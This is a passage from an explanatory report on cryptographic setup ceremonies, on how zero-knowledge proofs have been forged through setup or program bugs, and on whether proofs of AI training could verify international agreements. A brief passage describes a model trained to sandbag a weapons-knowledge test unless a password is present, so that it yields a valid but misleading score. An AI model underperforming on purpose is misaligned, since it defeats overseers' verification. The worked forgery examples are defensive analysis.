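Bowe and Davies let contributors choose their own equipment and method, so that a single kind of attack would be less likely to compromise them all. Filippo Valsorda wrote a second version of the ceremony program, which several contributors used. Another developer created a trusted way of building the software. These measures addressed the fault Todd had found in 2016, when everyone ran the same disc.

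The parameters covered only Phase 1. The Zcash Company then held a Phase 2 for Sapling, its second system of private payments.

The Perpetual Powers of Tau extends the same idea to much larger statements and has no closing date. Privacy & Scaling Explorations' *Perpetual Powers of Tau Project* (2023) describes a chain in which the coordinator publishes a "challenge", a contributor sends back a "response", and the coordinator turns it into the next challenge. A project that needs parameters takes the latest response, checks the whole chain up to that point, applies a random beacon and starts its own Phase 2. A project that branches off later therefore benefits from every contributor an earlier one had, plus any who joined in between.

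Ethereum needed KZG commitments, which require no Phase 2, for an upgrade that would help it handle more transactions. People could contribute through a web page, run a program on their own computer, or write a program themselves. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, offered funding for unusual contributions and reported that some people had written a working program in an afternoon. It assured them that a faulty program could do no harm because the coordinator would reject an incorrect result, but the coordinator could not detect whether a correct result had been computed from a predictable secret.

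The complete transcript of the ceremony is 242 megabytes. Anyone can check it on the ceremony's website, or with a separate program to avoid relying on the organisers' site. The Ethereum Foundation also lists two outside audits, one of the specification and its implementation and one of the coordinator's software.

### What a burnt laptop guards against

Amber Baldet and Patrick Mylund Nielsen made one of the 87 Zcash contributions in New York in March 2018, while a reporter from *Fortune* watched parts of the process. Their account, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2018), describes how they tried to make every choice unpredictable by rolling dice to pick the shops, the laptop, the box on the shelf and the hotel. They switched off their phones between shops and paid in cash where they could. To sell them a doctored laptop, an attacker would have had to guess where they were going or tamper with a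 large part of the laptops on sale in Manhattan.

They also worried that the computer's random number generator might be faulty. They filmed conversations with strangers in Union Square and Times Square and recorded on the subway, then hashed randomly chosen pieces of the video and combined the result with other random data and their own private inputs. They changed Valsorda's program to use a different generator seeded with this mixture. Someone who knew a weakness in the usual generator would still have had to reproduce the footage and guess the private inputs.

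The laptop ran the calculation in the hotel room with its disk encrypted and its Wi-Fi and Bluetooth off, finishing at about two in the morning. Nielsen copied the public result, took the laptop home and hid it in a closet that nobody could have reached without waking him. The next day they burned and smashed the laptop and the memory cards on Baldet's roof. This destroyed any trace of the secret left in the machine, but it could not undo an earlier leak.

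They acknowledged several gaps in their security. The hotel required identification and a credit card. They had no shielding to stop someone nearby from reading the laptop's electromagnetic emissions, and relied on nobody knowing where they were. They had hoped to run the calculation several times to make a compromised machine easier to detect, but the cheap laptop was too slow. They also accepted that they could hardly resist an active effort by law enforcement. In a ceremony between rival governments, state agencies would be the most important opponents.

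Ethereum reserved the first half of April 2023 for contributions that needed more time or unusual equipment, and the Ethereum Foundation recorded 14 of them. In one, two developers ran their team's own program on a Raspberry Pi 2, a small, cheap computer that they kept offline, and destroyed its memory card afterwards. Another group set off four pounds of explosive, used the ground tremor as a source of randomness and then shot the storage media with a rifle.

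The company Cryptosat computed its contribution aboard its Crypto 2 satellite on 4 and 5 April. Nobody can break into a satellite in orbit or plug a device into it. But Cryptosat operates the satellite and communicates with it by radio, so everyone else has to trust the company about which software ran and what the satellite sent back to Earth. Outsiders also cannot retrieve the computer to inspect it or watch anyone destroy it, whereas a laptop on a roof in New York is easier to observe, though also easier to steal.

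Another reason for elaborate contributions, according to the Ethereum Foundation, is that a dishonest coordinator would find them hard to fake. Inventing a thousand user names would be easy, but it would be harder to fabricate an event like the one in New York, where 40 people spent a day making an album while four air-gapped laptops recorded the music for use as randomness.

A transcript shows none of these precautions. Anyone can use it to check that each contributor knew a secret and applied it correctly, but the curve points from the satellite look the same as those from an ordinary browser. The evidence that a secret is gone is testimony, such as essays, photographs and a journalist's observations.

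### How many people made 141,416 contributions?

People who signed in with an Ethereum address made 132,021 of the contributions (93.36%), and people who used a GitHub account made the other 9,395. Neither method identifies a person, since anyone can have several addresses or accounts. After examining the transcript and blockchain activity, the Ethereum Foundation concluded that single entities had used linked addresses to contribute many times. It advises against treating the list of contributors as a list of different people, and doesn't estimate how many people took part.

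Repeat contributions do not weaken the parameters, since one honest contributor is still enough. But many contributions from the same person add no more security than one. The total of 141,416 contributions is therefore an upper limit on the number of independent contributors, and the true number could be far lower.

Repeat contributors could crowd out other people. Ethereum's coordinator chose the next contributor at random from those waiting. Someone who held 900 of the 1,000 waiting places would have received about nine turns out of ten, and many honest people might have given up. The organisers tried to prevent this by requiring each Ethereum address to have sent a minimum number of transactions before the ceremony began. People could still use several old addresses, but they could not create new qualifying ones once the ceremony had started.

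The organisers had trouble finding the right threshold, because a strict one keeps out newcomers as well as duplicates. They started at three transactions, raised it to 128 when they reopened the public queue in mid-April, then lowered it in steps to eight by the end of June. They also blocked accounts that contacted the system too often, but had to clear the blocklist four times because it included honest people.

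A verifier who wants to rely on the parameters can look for one contributor they have good reason to trust and largely ignore how many others took part. Zcash's 87 contributions may be as useful for this as Ethereum's 141,416, because many Zcash contributors published detailed accounts that readers can assess.

### How independent was the software?

A bug in one program can expose the secrets of every contributor who uses it, even if they do not know each other. A mixture of collusion and bugs could therefore break the Ethereum ceremony. Suppose all but ten contributors colluded, and those ten used the same program, which chose predictable secrets. The conspirators could then work out tau even if every other program was flawless. The Ethereum Foundation underestimated this danger when it wrote at the launch that breaking the ceremony would require every participant to collude or every implementation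 to have a bug.

The Foundation lists seven programs, written in five programming languages, that contributors could run on their own computers. Four of the seven used the same library, blst, for curve arithmetic. The special contributions used less varied software than their descriptions suggest. Twelve of the 14 ran the same Go program with the gnark-crypto library, including the satellite contribution and one that took its randomness from a dog eating biscuits off the floor.

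The coordinator checked each result, so a mistake in the arithmetic would probably have been caught. Leaked or predictable secrets are more dangerous because the results would still pass every check. The unusual sources of randomness protected against a weak random number generator, but not against a program that leaked the finished secret. An air gap makes such a leak harder, and destroying the machine removes any trace of the secret left on it.

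Todd's criticism also applies to the layers beneath the ceremony program, since seven ceremony programs can still depend on the same operating system or make of chip. Baldet and Nielsen used Valsorda's version, but they built it with a standard Go compiler and ran it on a standard copy of the Ubuntu operating system. They recorded a hash of each file, which allows others to confirm which versions they used but not that those versions were free of back doors.

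### Why Zcash stopped needing ceremonies

Zcash keeps its hidden coins in pools, each with its own rules for private payments. The first two pools, Sprout and Sapling, depended on ceremonies. A third, Orchard, opened in May 2022 and uses Halo 2. Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* (2026) describes Halo 2 as a proof system without a trusted setup, which this report calls a transparent proof system.

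Pruden and Matlala recount that critics of the 2016 ceremony thought it required too much trust for a system meant to be decentralised. Adding contributors made a conspiracy less plausible, but nobody could prove that the secrets were gone. Switching to Halo 2 removed this objection because it has no setup secret to delete.

Orchard nevertheless had a serious flaw. On 29 May 2026 Taylor Hornby, a security researcher, found a way to create counterfeit coins with help from an AI model that Anthropic had released the day before. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that Hornby wrote a complete attack program and tried it on a private test network, where it produced unlimited, undetectable counterfeit coins. The flaw had existed since the pool opened four years earlier.

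The error was in the circuit, the set of equations that every payment proof must satisfy. Part of it multiplies a curve point by a number through a long series of doublings and additions. The developers explain in *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* that the equations made the prover use the same point throughout the series but did not require it to be the correct one. A cheat could substitute a different point for part of the calculation and get a false result accepted. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026) reports that Josh Swihart, whose company led the repair, blamed these handwritten equations and not the underlying cryptography.

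Nobody can rule out cryptographically that someone had already used the flaw, but the developers found no sign of it. Their main evidence is a "turnstile", which counts the coins that enter and leave each pool and stops more from leaving than have entered. This protects the rest of the currency but reveals little about activity inside a pool. A counterfeiter could have withdrawn fake coins in place of real ones, and the shortage would appear only when the last honest owners tried to withdraw theirs.

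Wilcox and colleagues think earlier attacks are unlikely, partly because leading cryptographers had missed the flaw despite years of scrutiny. They also say that users should not have to rely on this assessment, which is sensible because two of them had founded or worked for the project's original company.

The network froze Orchard on 2 June and completed the repair a day later. The repair changed the circuit, but because Halo 2 needs no ceremony, the developers could publish the new software as soon as it was ready. Groth16 would have required a new Phase 2 for the corrected circuit, and the pool might have stayed frozen while contributors took their turns.

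Zcash opened a replacement pool, Ironwood, on 28 July and limited Orchard to withdrawals, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). The new pool uses the corrected circuit and has undergone formal verification, in which researchers try to prove mathematically that a design follows its intended rules. An attempt to withdraw more from Orchard than the turnstile allows would expose counterfeiting, but coins that owners never move could continue to hide it.

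Zcash launched its Sprout pool with the parameters from the six-person ceremony. The pool closed on 5 November 2026, when an upgrade ended support for the only type of transaction it could use, according to The Block's *Zcash's major network upgrade NU7 goes live on mainnet* (2026). About 12,224 coins were still in the pool, and their owners can no longer spend them.

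## How have proofs been forged without defeating a ceremony?

Orchard had no setup secret to steal, but a cheat could still have used its proofs to counterfeit money. Systems that rely on ceremonies have failed in similar ways. Even an honest ceremony guarantees only that one number stays secret. Sound proofs also require a correct protocol, correct deployment, and a program or equations that check what everyone thinks they check. Faults in each of these have made false proofs possible without anyone recovering a pooled setup secret.

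### Points that Zcash should not have published

Zcash's first payment proofs used BCTV14, a proof system from 2014. The BCTV14 paper's instructions for computing the public parameters mistakenly produced some points that no prover needs. In February 2019, the Electric Coin Company, formerly the Zcash Company, revealed that these extra points let a cheater turn a valid proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another.

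A statement in such a system has public values, which the verifier sees, and private values, which only the prover knows. Vac's *The infinite inflation glitch* explains the forgery. The verifier computes a point from the public values, adds the prover's main point, and uses the sum in the later checks. A cheating prover can change a public value and keep the sum the same by making the opposite change to the main point. To prevent this, the prover must also supply a control point, which must equal the main point multiplied by a secret number. The setup should publish points already multiplied by that number for the private values only, so that nobody can make a control point for a main point that includes public values.

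Suppose the secret multiplier is 6 and each unit of a public value adds 3 to the verifier's point, with all arithmetic modulo 101 as before. A forger has an honestly generated proof for the public value 5 and wants to forge one for the public value 9.

| | Honest proof | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|
| Public value | 5 | 9 |
| Verifier's point | 15 | 27 |
| Prover's main point | 20 | 8 |
| Sum used in the later checks | 35 | 35 |
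| Control point (6 × main point) | 19 | 48 |

The forger gets the new main point by subtracting four copies of [3] from [20]. The control point is harder to get, because the forger doesn't know the 6. But the faulty setup also published [6 × 3], or [18]. Subtracting four copies of [18] from the honest control point [19] gives [48], which is correct, and the proof passes every check.

Gabizon (2019), in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant*, states that a valid proof for some public values is enough to make a proof for any others. In an AI agreement, the public values would probably include the commitment to a model's weights. With a flaw like this, a state could train one small model honestly and use its proof to make proofs for any other model.

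The extra points were in the ceremony transcript but not in the parameter file that Zcash users downloaded, because the software left out of that file everything that provers did not need. The company had published the transcript so that outsiders could check the ceremony, and anyone with a copy could have made false proofs. Checking the transcript would not have revealed the problem, since the contributors had computed every point as the protocol required.

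Gabizon had helped design that ceremony protocol. He noticed the mistake on 1 March 2018 while preparing a presentation on the protocol, according to Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*. By then the error had been in the BCTV14 paper for about four years and in Zcash since its launch in 2016. Several experts had missed it. Parno (2015), in *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*, had found a different mistake in the same family of proof systems. Fuchsbauer (2017), in *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs*, had adapted the system and copied the flaw, which he later corrected. The company's own cryptographers had tried to write a security proof and noticed nothing wrong.

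Only four people at the company knew of the discovery. They deleted the public copy of the transcript and pretended it had gone missing by accident. Gabizon suggested an emergency switch to new parameters. His colleague Sean Bowe proposed hiding the repair in Sapling, an upgrade the company had already planned, by moving the old pool to Groth16 with parameters from a new ceremony. They chose Bowe's plan, and Sapling took effect on 28 October 2018. In November Bowe rebuilt the transcript from the original participants' DVDs, and the company warned two other projects that used the same proof system. It told the public on 5 February 2019 about the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2019-7167 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

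For almost eight months, a few people knew how to counterfeit Zcash and kept the flaw secret while they prepared a fix. A state that found such a flaw in jointly generated parameters could also keep it secret and exploit it.

The company believes that nobody exploited the flaw. Few people had the necessary skill, the transcript had few downloads, and a search of the blockchain found no sign of a trace that an attack might have left. The company also saw no shortage of coins in the affected pool, but, as with Orchard, a counterfeiter could have withdrawn fake coins in place of real ones.

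Examining the proofs cannot settle whether any were forged, because a forged proof passes the same checks as an honest one. A forger who reused points from someone else's published proof might have left a visible match, but could have avoided this by starting from a fresh proof of their own.

A security proof for this exact list of points would probably have caught the error, because its author would have had to consider everything an attacker can see. BCTV14 had no such proof. Its designers relied mainly on its similarity to Pinocchio, an older system that did have a proof. Gabizon's paper proves BCTV14 secure without the extra points, under certain mathematical conditions. The company's failed attempt at a proof shows that other people have to check such proofs too. A simpler check might also have worked. Neither provers nor verifiers used the extra points, so somebody could have compared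 the published points with those the software needed and asked why the ceremony produced the rest.

### A ceremony that stopped after Phase 1

Veil Cash, a service for private payments, and Foom Cash, a lottery, used Groth16 proofs to decide who could withdraw money. Both went live without any Phase 2 contributions. In February 2026 people noticed and used forged proofs to empty both services' accounts. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains how the mistake made forgery possible.

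The three points of a Groth16 proof hide the numbers A, B and C. The verifier computes a fourth point from the public values of the statement, and the number it hides is X here. The proof passes if

A × B = alpha × beta + X × gamma + C × delta.

Alpha, beta and delta are the secrets from the two phases of the ceremony. The setup divides the parameters for public values by gamma and those for private values by delta. Using different divisors stops a prover from mixing the two kinds.

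If gamma and delta are equal, the last two terms merge into (X + C) × delta. The forger can make this zero by choosing C = −X, because anyone can compute the point that hides X and negate it. That leaves A × B = alpha × beta. The points that hide alpha and beta are in the verifier's published key, so the forger copies them into the proof as A and B. The equation now holds for any public values, and the forger has not used any private data.

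Suppose alpha is 4, beta is 9 and X is 30, and both gamma and delta are 1. The forger submits 4, 9 and −30, which is 71 modulo 101. The left side is 36. The right side is 36 + 30 + 71 = 137, which is also 36 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts. If two Phase 2 contributors had raised delta to 6, as in the earlier example, the right side would be 36 + 30 + 71 × 6 = 492, which is 88 modulo 101, and the verifier would reject the proof. The forger would then need a C that hides −30 divided by 6, and they couldn't compute it without knowing delta.

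The forger never learns alpha, beta or tau, so Phase 1 stays secret, but that secrecy no longer prevents forgery. The attack would work even if gamma and delta were the same secret value, because the forger doesn't need to know either one.

Veil and Foom both used snarkjs, which sets gamma and delta to 1 when it starts Phase 2 and relies on contributors to change delta. The software produces a working verifier even if nobody contributes.

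Around 20 February 2026, somebody drained one of Veil's pools of its entire balance of 2.9 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), or about $5,000, by withdrawing 0.1 ETH 29 times in a single transaction. Each withdrawal required a serial number that nobody had used before, and the attacker made up all 29. According to Rekt News' *Default Settings*, the security group Decurity then rescued 2.025 ETH from Veil's other pools, and the attacker later returned the 2.9 ETH without explanation. zkSecurity's summary says 5 ETH was taken, while its detailed account says 2.9, possibly because the summary includes the rescued ETH, which brings the total to almost 5.

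A few days later the same method worked against Foom, which ran on two blockchains, Ethereum and Base. A member of zkSecurity's team took 99.97% of the tokens in the Base contract under a public bounty that Foom had offered since June 2025. Somebody else, whom Rekt News' *The Unfinished Proof* (2026) identifies as Decurity, took 99.99% on Ethereum. zkSecurity describes both as white-hat actions, in which a friendly hacker takes the money before a thief can.

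Published figures for Foom differ. zkSecurity gives about $1.5 million in its summary and about $1.4 million later, while Rekt News reports a loss of $2.26 million. Neither explains the gap, but the dollar value of tokens depends on the assumed price. Whether to call the money lost is also disputed. zkSecurity, whose employee took part, objects to websites that reported an attack. Rekt News reports that the hacker who claimed the bounty received $320,000 and that the bounty led to an argument.

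Anyone could have spotted the fault by reading the published verification key, in which the same point appears twice. Ordinary testing would not have found it, because honest proofs work normally when gamma and delta are equal. Pashov Audit Group had reviewed Veil's code, but the agreed scope excluded the contract that contained the key. zkSecurity admits that the same thing could have happened to a project it had audited, since clients often don't share the final deployment, and says it will now insist on seeing it. Dedaub searched many blockchains for keys with the repeated point at zkSecurity's request, and found no affected contract with much money in it.

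Comparing delta with gamma shows only whether somebody skipped Phase 2 altogether. If a developer made the only contribution and kept the secret, delta would differ from gamma, but the developer could still forge proofs. To rule that out, a verifier must check the Phase 2 transcript, find a contributor worth trusting, and confirm that the key in use is the transcript's final key.

### A valid proof about a faulty program

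In March 2026 Google announced that it had found more efficient designs for a calculation that a future quantum computer could use to break elliptic-curve cryptography. Fearing that the details would help attackers, Google kept the designs secret and published zero-knowledge proofs that it had them (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits produced a false proof that it had an even better design, and Google's verification software accepted it.

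A quantum circuit is a list of operations on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Google claimed to have two circuits that add elliptic-curve points, one with few qubits and one with few Toffoli gates, a kind of operation that is expensive on quantum hardware. An ordinary computer can't simulate most quantum circuits, but it can simulate the restricted kind that Google used. Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit as its private input and does the following:

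1. Publish a hash of the circuit, which commits Google to it.
2. Derive 9,024 test inputs from the circuit itself, so that nobody can choose easy ones.
3. Simulate the circuit on each input and compare the result with the correct answer.
4. Count the operations and qubits, and stop with an error if they exceed the claimed limits.

A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have at most about a 1 in 2¹³⁰ chance of passing all 9,024 tests. Google accepted a small share of errors because the quantum attack works despite them.

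Google then ran the program on SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which is software that proves an ordinary program ran correctly on an input that stays private. SP1 splits the run into pieces, proves each piece with a hash-based system and combines the proofs. These proofs do not hide the private input, so SP1 wraps the final one in a Groth16 proof that does.

Keegan Ryan forged the proof without the setup secret that its Groth16 step depends on. He looked for a private input that would make Google's program report the wrong numbers, according to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*.

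He found two kinds of bug. One was a memory-safety error. The program did not check that the circuit file was well formed, so a malformed file could make it carry out resource-intensive operations without counting them. The other was a logic error that let a circuit erase information in a way that real quantum operations cannot. This made it much easier to design a small circuit that gave the right answers, although no quantum computer could run it.

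| Claimed upper limit | Google's low-gate circuit | Google's low-qubit circuit | Trail of Bits' forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

Although the forged proof claimed that its circuit used zero Toffoli gates, the circuit actually used 5,980,691, more than twice as many as either of Google's. Any expert would have been suspicious of a count of zero, but the forger could have used the same bug to claim a more believable number.

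SP1 worked as intended. It proved that the program had run exactly as written and finished without an error, which was all the cryptography could prove. Ryan thinks Google probably left out the check to save time, because every step a program runs adds to the time needed to generate the proof. Proving a whole training run would involve far more steps, which would give developers a stronger reason to leave out such checks.

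Somebody would have found these bugs sooner by reviewing the program as a cheat would, assuming that any byte of private input might have been chosen to exploit it. Testing honest circuits or using more random inputs could not have revealed the bugs, because the fault was in the program that ran the tests. Ryan credits Google for making his review possible by publishing the simulator and clear instructions. He also had to study the compiled program, because the source code alone did not determine how it would handle a malformed file.

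A zkVM can also have faults of its own. According to *Default Settings*, the security firm OtterSec found six zkVMs that computed a random challenge without first hashing all the values under the prover's control. A prover could therefore see the challenge and then choose the unhashed values to make the equations balance. To demonstrate the danger, OtterSec invited people to submit a valid proof that they knew a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which has none. Each repair took one or two lines of code. The Orchard flaw was just as small, and BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) traces it to the use of one function where the code needed another.

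Google corrected its program and issued new proofs. It did not need a new ceremony, because SP1's Groth16 parameters depend on the zkVM's own checks, not on the program it runs. But each compiled program has its own verification key, and Google's revised paper lists a different key from the one Ryan's forgery used. Anyone who still accepted the old key would also accept forgeries. Two states that repaired a shared program would therefore have to agree on when to stop accepting the old key and what to do about proofs they had already accepted under it.

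The forgery showed that the original proofs were not enough to establish Google's scientific claim, though it did not refute the claim, as Trail of Bits acknowledges. People who published their circuits soon provided better evidence. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes a circuit with 17 more qubits than Google's smallest, 1,192 in total, and somewhat fewer Toffoli gates. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on an open competition whose best entry by late July needed 1,151 qubits and about 1.3 million Toffoli gates. That entry solves a slightly easier version of the problem, but a variant closer to Google's version needed 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates, still below Google's figures.

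In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, confirms the bugs and concludes that researchers should publish such results openly. A state that wants to keep its models secret cannot do that. It also could not count on outsiders to support its claim if the proof came into doubt, as Schrottenloher did for Google. Google claimed that circuits of a certain size exist, which other people could support by building their own. A proof of training concerns one particular run, so a rival cannot check it by training its own model within the limits.

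## Do proofs about AI training need a ceremony?

Proofs about AI training do not need a ceremony. Developers can build them with commitments that involve no setup secret. These proofs are longer, but two governments could easily handle them. The bigger obstacle is that proving the full training of a large model still takes far too much computation, and a ceremony would not reduce it enough to matter.

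### Three claims about a model

A developer could try to prove any of these claims:

- The model came from a stated training procedure, run on committed data.
- The committed model gets a certain score on test data that the verifier chose.
- The committed model produced a certain output.

An agreement that limits training, for example to one million steps, needs a proof of training. A test score reveals little about training, since two million steps could lead to the same score as one million. A proof about a single output (a proof of inference) provides even less information about training, but it could show that a company is running the model it committed to.

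Test scores might be enough for an agreement that limits what models can do, such as a ban on models that score too well on a test of weapons knowledge. But low scores are easy to fake. A developer could train a model to answer such questions badly unless the prompt contains a password, and then give a valid proof of the true but misleading score.

Proofs of training can also expose developers' trade secrets. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the proof or the verifier's program contains a description of the training process, which is often a trade secret. Each state could keep its data and weights private but would have to show its rival how it trains. Even then, the proof would cover only the runs a state declares.

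### The commitment decides the question

Many proofs about neural networks rely on sumcheck, a protocol for checking a long sum without adding it up. This is useful because most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, where every result is a sum of products.

Suppose a prover has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. The polynomial g(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy takes these four values when x and y are each 0 or 1. Again keeping only remainders modulo 101, the protocol runs as follows:

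1. The prover adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 8 and 9, add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 10. The prover must now justify the value of 8 + x there, which is 18.
3. The prover sends g(10, y), which is 32y − 7. The verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are −7 and 25, add up to 18.
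4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, and works out that g(10, 4) should be 121, or 20 modulo 101. It then asks the prover to open the commitment at that point.

A prover who falsely claimed a total of 18 would have to send a line other than 8 + x in the first step. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so the prover would almost certainly still have a false value to prove when it had to open the commitment. Sumcheck saves no work with four numbers, but it takes only about 30 rounds to check a sum of a billion numbers.

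None of these steps uses a setup secret. Only the commitment scheme might need one, so the whole system needs a ceremony if it uses KZG commitments, for example, but not if it uses Pedersen commitments.

A Pedersen commitment to a list uses a separate curve point for each number. To commit to 3 and 4 with the points G and H, the prover publishes 3G + 4H. This is binding only if nobody knows how G and H are related. A prover who knew that H was 35G could later claim that the list was 38 and 3, because 3 + 4 × 35 and 38 + 3 × 35 both equal 143. The two sides can prevent this by deriving both points from a public hash function. To hide the list as well, the prover adds a random multiple of a third point.

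Pedersen commitments are longer than KZG commitments. One efficient layout, from a 2018 proof system called Hyrax, arranges the numbers in a square and commits to each row separately. A model with 2³⁰ (about a billion) weights would need 32,768 rows, so its commitment would be about 1.6 megabytes, compared with 48 bytes for KZG. But the Pedersen scheme would need only about 32,768 public points. Committing to all the weights at once with KZG would take about a billion powers of tau, four times as many as the Perpetual Powers of Tau provides. A prover could avoid this limit by splitting the weights into several polynomials.

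### What the published systems use

The first practical proof of training, by Garg and colleagues in 2023, covered only logistic regression, a simple statistical model with one weight for each input. The same year, *zkDL* described a proof of training for deep neural networks that needs no ceremony because it combines sumcheck with Pedersen commitments. Sources disagree about how long it takes to prove one iteration, which is one update of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) after it processes a small batch of examples. For a network with 10 million parameters, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* gives less than a second, while *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives tens of seconds.

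*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, a system that keeps the proof short however long the training lasts. After each iteration, the prover makes a new proof that the latest update was correct and that a valid proof exists for everything before it, so the final proof covers the whole run. Kaizen uses sumcheck with polynomial commitments that a prover can combine. Some commitments of this kind need a setup secret and others don't, so this description does not settle whether Kaizen needs a ceremony.

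In ZKAudit, also from 2024, the developer first proves that it trained the committed model correctly. The auditor can then request proofs about other properties of the model or its data. The proofs are about 9 kilobytes long and take 6 milliseconds to check. This speed suggests that ZKAudit uses a scheme like KZG, because checking a Pedersen commitment to a large model usually takes longer.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Needs a ceremony? |
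|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Training | About 1,000 | 600 seconds, plus 3,690 to commit | 350 MB | Unclear |
| zkDL (2023) | Training | 10 million | Under a second or tens of seconds per iteration | – | No |
| Kaizen (2024) | Training | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per iteration | 1.63 MB for the whole run | Unclear |
| ZKAudit (2024) | Training, then other properties | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per iteration | 9 kB per iteration | Probably |
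| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A test score | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds per test of 512 tokens | 17 to 20 MiB | No |

The figures for Garg's system, Kaizen and ZKAudit come from a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which lists the resources each system uses but not the setup it needs. Two states considering one of the systems marked "unclear" would have to find out which commitment scheme its software uses.

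More recent proofs of training cover narrower tasks. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a system for proving LoRA fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing language model by training a small set of additional weights. The proof covers a full training iteration, which consists of running the model forward, working backward to compute how each weight should change, and updating the weights. It does not show where the original model came from.

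*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof of training for XGBoost models, which consist of many decision trees built one after another to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The proof checks that every split in the finished trees was the best available for the committed data, rather than repeating the training, and it can check many trees at once. There is no obvious equivalent for neural networks, because their final weights depend on the whole sequence of updates.

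ZKBoost uses vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), in which the prover and verifier jointly generate random values that commit the prover to its data. Proofs of this kind generally need no ceremony, but both sides have to be online. The proof also convinces only the verifier who took part, because that verifier knows secrets it could use to forge a convincing record of the exchange. Two states could each convince the other this way, but neither could use the record to convince an ally or an international court.

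Systems for proving inference now handle much larger models. zkLLM (2024) runs on the elliptic curve BLS12-381, which supports both KZG and Pedersen commitments, so the choice of curve does not show whether a system needs a ceremony. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents a version of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, whose outputs a developer can prove. Wang claims that the system needs no trusted setup but also writes that it uses a "structured reference string", the usual name for parameters made from a setup secret. The claim that it needs no trusted setup is more plausible, because the system uses the Pasta curves, which lack the practical pairing that KZG requires.

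### A hundred days for a small network

At 882 seconds per iteration, Kaizen would need about 102 days to prove a training run of 10,000 iterations and 28 years to prove a run of a million. These figures are for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with about 10 million parameters, processing only 16 images per iteration. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and process far more data per iteration.

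A developer could divide the work among many computers by saving the weights after every iteration, proving the iterations separately and combining the proofs. A hundred machines could then do the hundred days' work in little more than a day. But this does not reduce the total computation, which is the limit for the largest models. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks in which proving an inference took at least 10,000 times as much computation as the inference itself. If training had the same overhead, a developer that trained a model on 10,000 chips for a month would need 100 million chips for another month to prove it, which is more than any state could spare.

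The verifier could instead ask for proofs of a random sample of iterations. The developer would publish a hash of the weights after each of 10,000 iterations, and the verifier would then pick 100 iterations to check. At Kaizen's speed, proving those would take about a day, plus some time to show that the weights match the hashes. If the developer had broken the rules in 1% of the iterations, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. But the developer could cheat in a single iteration by replacing the weights with those of a model it trained elsewhere, and the sample would miss that iteration 99% of the time.

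zkDL might be much faster. At one second per iteration, 10,000 iterations would take less than three hours, and even at 30 seconds they would take about three and a half days. Nobody has shown that this speed carries over to models with billions of parameters. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* concludes that proofs of training are feasible for "useful, albeit limited, models".

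### Proving a score instead

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT ("zero knowledge proof of training for large language models") proves how well the finished model scores on a test. Despite its name, it does not prove the training run, so proving takes the same time whether training lasted a thousand iterations or a million.

The verifier and the developer first agree on what to measure and which scores are acceptable. The usual measure is the loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting the next word of a text. The developer then commits to the weights before the verifier reveals the test texts, because a developer who knew the texts in advance could train a model to do well only on them.

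To make the proof, the developer runs the model on the texts and commits to the results of every layer. Sumcheck then works backward through the network, turning a claim about each layer's output into one claim about the layer's input and another about its weights. Each layer's input is the previous layer's output, so the step repeats until the claims reach the test texts, which the verifier already has. Finally, the developer opens its commitments to prove the claims about the weights.

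Sumcheck works only with addition and multiplication, but language models also use functions such as exponentials. For these, the developer shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The verifier calculates the table itself, because a developer who chose the table could put false outputs in it.

The system uses Pedersen commitments in the Hyrax layout, so it needs no ceremony. Liang and colleagues estimate that forging a proof would be about as hard as guessing a 127-bit number.

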